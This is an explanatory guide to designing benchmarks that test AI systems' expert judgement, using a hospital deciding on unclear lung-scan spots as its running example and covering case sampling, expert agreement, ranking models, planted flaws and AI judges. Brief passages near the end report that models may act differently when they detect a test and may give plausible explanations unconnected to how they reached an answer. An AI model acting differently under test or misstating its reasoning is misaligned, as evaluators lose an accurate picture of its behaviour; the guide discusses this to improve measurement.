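Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an AI system can decide what to do about an unclear spot on a lung scan.

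### Naming the judgement

Bean and colleagues recommend starting with a precise definition of the ability being tested and listing what the definition leaves out. In radiology, "choosing between a biopsy, a later scan and no action when the image is inconclusive" is narrow enough to test, while "radiological judgement" is too vague. In their review, 78.2% of benchmarks defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

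Before anyone runs a model, the hospital should also write down what would count as lacking the judgement, so that no one can easily explain a failure away afterwards. A system would lack it if it recommended a biopsy for almost every spot, or gave the same advice for a healthy 40-year-old and a frail 90-year-old who did not want treatment.

Test builders also need to score all the work they intend to make claims about. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, compared the work that three benchmarks require with the work they score. In all three, including GDPval, the scored work was narrower than the required work.

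### Collecting decisions from practitioners

Asking radiologists to list what matters would miss whatever they know but cannot state. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for uncovering this knowledge, mostly through interviews about particular cases. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research*, a systematic review, includes 35 studies of how experts manage a particular clinical situation. Twenty-three of them used the critical decision method, which Klein's team developed while working with fire commanders.

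The method grew out of the technique Flanagan described in *The critical incident technique* (1954). During the Second World War he had asked pilots about specific occasions, such as a combat flight on which they became disoriented. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) explains how to choose the incidents and what to ask about them. The interviewer looks for a real incident, usually from the past three months, in which experience mattered and a novice might have failed. As in the fire study, the expert tells the whole story and the interviewer marks the decision points on a timeline. At each one, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed and expected, what information was missing, and what mistake a novice might have made.

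The answers about novices are especially useful to test builders because they supply wrong choices that look reasonable.

Finding the right experts is difficult. Klein and MacGregor warn that rank and years of service do not always reflect skill, and that the most skilled people may be too busy for long interviews or dislike talking about their work. The interviews also take a long time. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, a guide to assessing surgeons, suggests that this stage typically needs more than 15 experts and three to six months.

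*Developing and preliminary testing of temporal occlusion decision scenarios in dynamic contexts* (McGuigan, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn experts' cases into a test. The researchers worked with four experienced Swedish police teachers to draw up ten scenarios for patrol officers. Nine other police teachers rated how realistic each was and how well it would separate skilled officers from less skilled ones. The researchers filmed six and kept four after trying them out. Each film stops just before a key event, and the viewer says what will happen next and what to do. The researchers have not yet tested whether experienced officers do better than novices.

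### Sampling the cases

Interviews about memorable incidents typically focus on emergencies and other rare or very challenging events, according to *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the American health research agency AHRQ. A test made only of these cases would be a poor guide to performance in an ordinary week, but a random sample of ordinary cases would contain few that require judgement.

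One compromise is to choose cases in proportion to how common they are multiplied by how much harm a mistake would do. The hospital might start with these invented figures:

| Kind of case | Share of real cases | Harm from a mistake | Share × harm | Cases in a test of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1 | 90 | 97 |
| Unclear | 9% | 5 | 45 | 49 |
| Unclear and dangerous | 1% | 50 | 50 | 54 |

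A random sample of 200 would contain only about two cases of the last kind. The harm figures are judgements that the hospital would have to get from experts. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) similarly has specialists rate how much each mental ability matters for a task.

The hospital must be careful when it reports the result, because the score depends on the mix of cases. A system that handled 99% of the clear cases correctly, 80% of the unclear ones and 40% of the dangerous ones would score 78% on this test, but it would be right about 97% of the time on an ordinary run of patients. The 78% is the better guide to how much harm its mistakes would do.

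### Separating judgement from execution

A system may fail because it chose the wrong approach or because it made a mistake in carrying out the right one. TasteVal separates these causes by having a fixed coding agent carry out every experiment. Another method is to give every candidate the same tools, so that bad arithmetic, for example, is unlikely to explain a failure.

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) wrote 30 mechanics problems in two versions, one solvable and one physically impossible. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down, and the load lifts the beam's left end. In the impossible version, a gauge reading puts that end below its starting position. A model that solves the solvable version can do the mechanics, so if it treats the impossible one as valid, it probably did not check the premise.

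Knowing the mechanics and questioning the premise were partly separate abilities. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 other problems of the same kinds and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the 25 but rejected only 7 of the impossible ones.

### Choosing a reference standard

The hospital could score answers against outcomes, the views of an expert panel, or later history, much as the tests of research taste did. For most spots, a biopsy or two years of scans will show whether the spot was cancer. But outcomes are a fair standard only over many cases, because a sensible decision to wait sometimes turns out badly. The hospital also never learns what would have happened if the doctor had chosen differently.

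A panel of experts can judge any case, including one whose outcome nobody will ever know, but its members may share mistaken habits. Later events, such as a change in medical guidelines, can show that a minority of experts was right. These events are less useful for testing a model trained after the change, because its training data may describe the change.

The hospital could also use one of these standards to check another. It could have a panel label every case, then compare the panel's labels with the outcomes that are known to estimate how often the panel is right.

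### The ceiling set by disagreement

When the standard is expert opinion, even a perfect candidate will not score 100%. Suppose experts compare pairs of reports, and each expert independently picks the better report 80% of the time. Two experts agree 68% of the time, because both are right in 64% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong in 4% (0.2 × 0.2). A perfect candidate would match the majority of three experts 89.6% of the time, because all three are right in 51.2% of comparisons and exactly two are right in 38.4%.

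A model as good as one expert will agree with that majority about 74% of the time, since 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 0.738. The same calculation gives the score for other levels of ability:

| How often the model picks the better report | How often it agrees with the majority |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% |
| 70% | 66% |
| 80% (one expert) | 74% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 90% |

A score of 74% is expert level here, though it may look mediocre. With 500 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is about 4 points either way, so the test can distinguish a model that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80%, but not 83% from 80%.

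A larger panel helps only a little. The majority of five experts is right 94% of the time, and the model as good as one expert then scores 77%. The builders could instead keep only the pairs on which all three experts agreed, which would make the labels right 98.5% of the time. But this would remove 48% of the pairs, and in practice most of those would be the close calls the test was meant to include.

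The calculation assumes that the experts make their mistakes independently. If they all trained in the same department and share a prejudice, they will agree more than 68% of the time without being right more often. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that the labels are correct.

### Recruiting the expert baseline

The people who set the labels should not also provide the baseline. In the example with three experts, a panel member agrees with the panel's majority 84% of the time, because their own vote helps decide it. An equally good expert outside the panel agrees 74% of the time. If the hospital compared the model with its own panel members, a model as good as they are would appear ten points worse.

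The people in the baseline should also work under the same conditions as the model. If the model can see the patient's old scans, the radiologists should see them too. If radiologists would normally consult a colleague, the hospital can let both them and the model ask for a second opinion, or report that it allowed neither to. It should give the radiologists enough time and pay to take the test seriously.

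### Scoring the test and checking what it predicts

A score for judgement should penalise false alarms as well as misses. One such measure, Youden's J, is the share of bad cases that a candidate flags minus the share of good cases that it flags. In Yang and Wang's test, the model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the 30 impossible problems and 14 of the 30 solvable ones, always rejecting the solvable ones on the grounds that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. Its J is 10/30 minus 14/30, or about −13 percentage points, so it did worse than chance at telling the two apart.

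Builders also have to decide whether strengths can make up for a serious mistake, as they can with an average but not with a pass requirement. When a question has no single right answer but some answers are better than others, the partial credit of a script concordance test may be fairer than either method.

The next step is to check that the scores predict something outside the test. Senior radiologists should outscore trainees. The hospital could then have the radiologists and several AI systems make recommendations on new patients for a year, without acting on the AI's advice, and see whether higher scorers make fewer serious mistakes. It should also check whether a cheap multiple-choice exam would have predicted those mistakes just as well, in which case the more expensive test has added nothing.

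### Cases that unfold

In an unfolding case, the candidate has to ask for the facts that an ordinary exam would supply. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced SDBench, a test in which an AI "gatekeeper" holds the patient's file and reveals a finding only on request, and every diagnostic test has a price. Physicians with a median of 12 years' experience diagnosed 20% of the cases correctly and spent an average of $2,963 per case.

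This format seems to require skills that static questions do not. *CDPR* (2026), a study of step-by-step diagnosis, found that strengths gained from static medical questions did not automatically carry over to choosing examinations one at a time.

The main weakness is the gatekeeper, which makes up a result consistent with the case when a candidate orders a test that was not in the original file. A careless result could count against a candidate who made a sensible request. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) points out that free-form requests are also harder to audit clinically, and uses a fixed set of evidence types instead. But a fixed set shows candidates options they might not have thought of. Either way, the builders need complete case files and clinicians to check what the gatekeeper reveals, so each case costs far more than an exam question.

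### Flaws that nobody mentions

Another format is to hide a mistake in the material and see whether the candidate notices it. In the "Chief Editor" task from *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), participants read a flawed draft article and decide whether to recommend publishing it.

In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices*, Castro, Schuchert and colleagues (2026) planted a different error in each of four copies of a technical specification, then had Claude Opus 4.8 build a simulation from each copy. The model caught two of the errors without help and a third after a hint, but never found the fourth.

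The two errors that the model caught unaided contradicted other statements in the specification. The fourth error, a missing correction for how substances move through porous material, ran consistently through the whole document. Fitting the simulation to experimental data hid most of the damage. The results still matched the measurements, although one fitted quantity was 41% lower than in every other build. Castro and colleagues recommend checking against something independent, such as a separate simulation. One attempt per error is too few to estimate how often the model would miss such flaws, but the study suggests what makes them hard to notice.

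Telling a model to look for mistakes makes the task much easier. In *MedPhysBench* (2026), which asked models to check medical physics calculations for errors, five leading models caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct calculations. But half of the calculations contained an error, and most of the errors were large. If only one in 100 calculations had an error, a model with those rates would flag about ten real errors and 40 correct calculations in every 1,000, so about four in five of the calculations it flagged would be correct.

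Planted errors may also be easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system for holding back unreliable answers to database questions. Checks by an AI judge held back 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors, but the system's overall score held back only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. Test builders can reduce this problem by planting mistakes that people or models have really made, as Castro and colleagues did. An expert still has to check that each flaw matters, that a careful reader could find it, and that the rest of the material has no unintended flaws.

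### Briefs to refuse or reframe

Sometimes good judgement means not doing the task as written. For example, the right response to Yang and Wang's 30 impossible problems is to reject them. The models were not warned that a problem might be flawed. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected two.

The results also depend heavily on how a model reports its answer. Three other recent models together failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems. In 11 of these replies, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version and still marked the original problem as "solved". A program that checks only the status would miss a flaw that anyone reading the whole reply would see.

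Yang and Wang then retested four models, replacing the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for an explanation. Three rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three of the four solved fewer valid ones. Builders should therefore use separate scores for whether a model detects a flaw and how it responds.

A brief can also be misleading even when the task is possible. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) contains 223 professional tasks, most of them based on real incidents, in which the obvious approach is wrong. In one, the model must write a performance improvement plan for a difficult senior engineer. According to the files, he has sued a former employer and is the only person responsible for three critical systems. An experienced manager would see that the plan might end up as evidence in court and would write it accordingly. Every leading model wrote an ordinary plan, in which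 some goals were vague and others depended on his colleagues' cooperation.

Writing such cases is slow because it is easy to give the answer away. Maloo found that some of the files gave it away, for instance by describing contract terms as "surprisingly loose", and rewrote them to contain only the raw facts. He also reworded important facts that stood out from the surrounding text, so that a model would have to notice them itself.

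Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in April 2026, passed 27.9% of the tasks, though newer models have since come out. A pass requires meeting all five mandatory criteria, so the pass rate is lower than the success rate on each criterion. A model with an independent 77% chance of meeting each one would pass about 27% of the time. The larger doubt is about the grading standard. Practitioners checked the scenarios, but AI models drafted the criteria and Maloo made the final selection, so another expert might consider some of the "wrong" approaches defensible.

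### Comparing good work with excellent work

To test discernment, builders can show a candidate two pieces of work and ask which is better. This avoids differences in how people use a rating scale, and it works for qualities that nobody can put into a checklist. But it takes a lot of expert time. Comparisons of professional work on GDPval took over an hour each, so having three experts each compare 500 such pairs would take at least 1,500 hours.

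Each comparison gives only a preference between two pieces. To turn many of them into a ranking, researchers often use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every piece a positive number called its strength. If the strengths of A and B are a and b, then

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Suppose three reports have strengths of 12, 3 and 1. The first beats the second with probability 12 ÷ 15, or 80%, and the second beats the third with probability 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. The model then predicts that the first will beat the third with probability 12 ÷ 13, or 92%, even if nobody has compared them. In practice, researchers start with the experts' choices and find the strengths that make those choices most probable. Elo ratings use the same formula on a different scale.

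The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all the pieces lie on a single scale of quality. It fits badly if experts prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or if half the panel values originality and the other half clarity. It also needs enough overlapping comparisons. If a piece wins every time, the data put no upper limit on its strength.

### TasteBench

In October 2026, researchers at the company Chance AI published a test of this kind called TasteBench in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). Three human experts compared 250 pairs of items in four areas: visual work such as posters, brand design, books, and technical material such as software diagrams. For each pair, the experts chose the item that was better made, more coherent and better suited to its brief, and the majority's choice became the label.

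Wu and colleagues found that candidates could score well without any taste. Always answering "A" scored 95.6%, because the better item was in position A in that share of the pairs. A rule that looked for telltale words in the file names scored 91.2%. Wu and colleagues prevented the first trick by shuffling the positions before they tested five AI models, and they recommend also removing such words from file names.

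The models scored between 94.8% and 97.2% overall. They all scored 100% on brands, books and technical material, and between 84% and 91% on visual work. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 differed by one pair.

The pairs were too easy for these scores to show that the models have expert taste. All three experts agreed on 247 of the 250 pairs. If each had picked the better item 80% of the time, as in the earlier example, all three would have agreed on only about 130. Agreement on 247 would be expected if each were right about 99.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues accept this and advise treating an area in which every model gets full marks as unmeasured.

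In the design, models would also see the same pair with no cue, with a correct cue about the period or community the work was for, and with a deliberately wrong cue. This could show how far a cue changes a model's choice. The researchers prepared ten such sets but did not collect expert labels or run any models on them, so TasteBench has no results on misleading cues.

A second version needs harder pairs, perhaps a prize-winning poster and one that only reached the shortlist. Experts would agree less often about these pairs, so the builders would need more pairs and more experts to get a precise score.

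### Oral follow-up

An examiner can also question a candidate about an answer. Questions from the critical decision method work well. For example, the examiner can ask which fact mattered most, or what the candidate would have done if the patient had been 20 years younger. A candidate who copied a standard answer may struggle to adapt it. Questioning also gives candidates the chance to explain a good reason for an unusual answer.

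Follow-up questions are expensive because a specialist has to be there for every attempt. They can also give away the answer, since asking "are you sure about the dose?" suggests that the dose is wrong. Examiners can reduce this risk by asking the same questions after right and wrong answers. A harder problem is that language models are good at producing plausible reasons that may have little to do with how they reached their answers. It is therefore safer to score whether the model changes its decision appropriately when the facts change than to score how convincing its explanation sounds.

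### Graders and AI judges

Good writing can hide poor judgement. In KWBench, models that failed a task still met roughly half of the non-mandatory criteria, because they did thorough, well-organised work on the wrong problem. A grader who gave one overall mark might have rated that work highly. Test builders can check their graders by including polished answers that are wrong and plainly written ones that are right.

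Many builders use AI judges because experts are slow and expensive, but a judge may have the same blind spots as the model it grades. If both have learned the same medical myth, the judge will mark the mistake as correct no matter how many times it is run. KWBench used Gemini 3 Flash to judge every answer, including that model's own. Using judges from several companies is safer, but they may have learned the same myth from similar training data.

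How well AI judges find flaws also depends on their instructions, especially when the flaw is an omission. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well models spot flaws in written reasoning. The judge caught 31% of omissions with a general instruction and 79% with a list of error types to look for, with false alarms on 20% of sound reasoning in both cases. An instruction aimed at omissions raised detection to 90%, but it also raised false alarms to 50%. Instructions had much less effect on how well the judge caught contradictions.

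Expert labels can improve an AI judge. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed specialists about actual AI answers, turned their reasoning into written standards, and adjusted a judge until it applied the standards as experts did. In a trial on AI news reporting, experts' agreement on neutrality was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge scored 0.86 out of 1 against their consensus, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. On source quality, it did much better than leading models without this preparation. Forum AI, the company that built the judge, ran the comparison itself.

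A calibrated automated judge can become unreliable as models change. The Center for AI Safety's judge for the Remote Labor Index matched human evaluators on older models but was too lenient with newer ones. Test builders therefore need new expert labels for each generation of models, which reduces the savings from automated grading.

### Keeping the test useful

A test of depth usually has few cases because each one is expensive, and repeating them does not make up for this. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), an AI system looked for planted flaws in 24 medical prediction models, three times each. It found 69 of 72. But the three attempts on each model always had the same result, so they contained no more information than one. The usual formula for the effective number of cases is

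effective cases = attempts / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of attempts per case and r is the correlation between their results. With three attempts per case and a perfect correlation, 72 attempts count as only 24 independent ones, and the 95% interval runs from 80% to 99%.

A model may also detect that it is being tested. If it has learned that test files often contain traps, it may search for them much more thoroughly than it would in ordinary work. Including many sound cases helps, because a model that searches too hard for traps will raise more false alarms on them. Builders can also use real requests with their original untidy wording, and compare the model's behaviour on the test with its behaviour in actual use.

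Leaked cases are a particular problem for tests based on published medical cases or famous incidents, since a model may have memorized the outcome. Bean and colleagues recommend checking the source material for earlier exposure and keeping some cases unpublished. They also suggest adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the test files in training data and remove them. The string works only if developers look for it and nobody has copied the cases without it.

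Once a test is well known, developers may train on similar cases even if they never see the real ones. Goldfarb and colleagues keep their test questions secret and aim to reuse about 65% of them in each new round and replace the rest. If scores rise on the reused questions but not on new ones of equal difficulty, the models have probably learned the test.

Secrecy also has a drawback, because outsiders cannot correct mistakes in questions they cannot see. Yang and Wang cite an audit of Humanity's Last Exam that revised almost half of its questions. Builders who keep their cases secret could pay independent specialists to check them under a confidentiality agreement.
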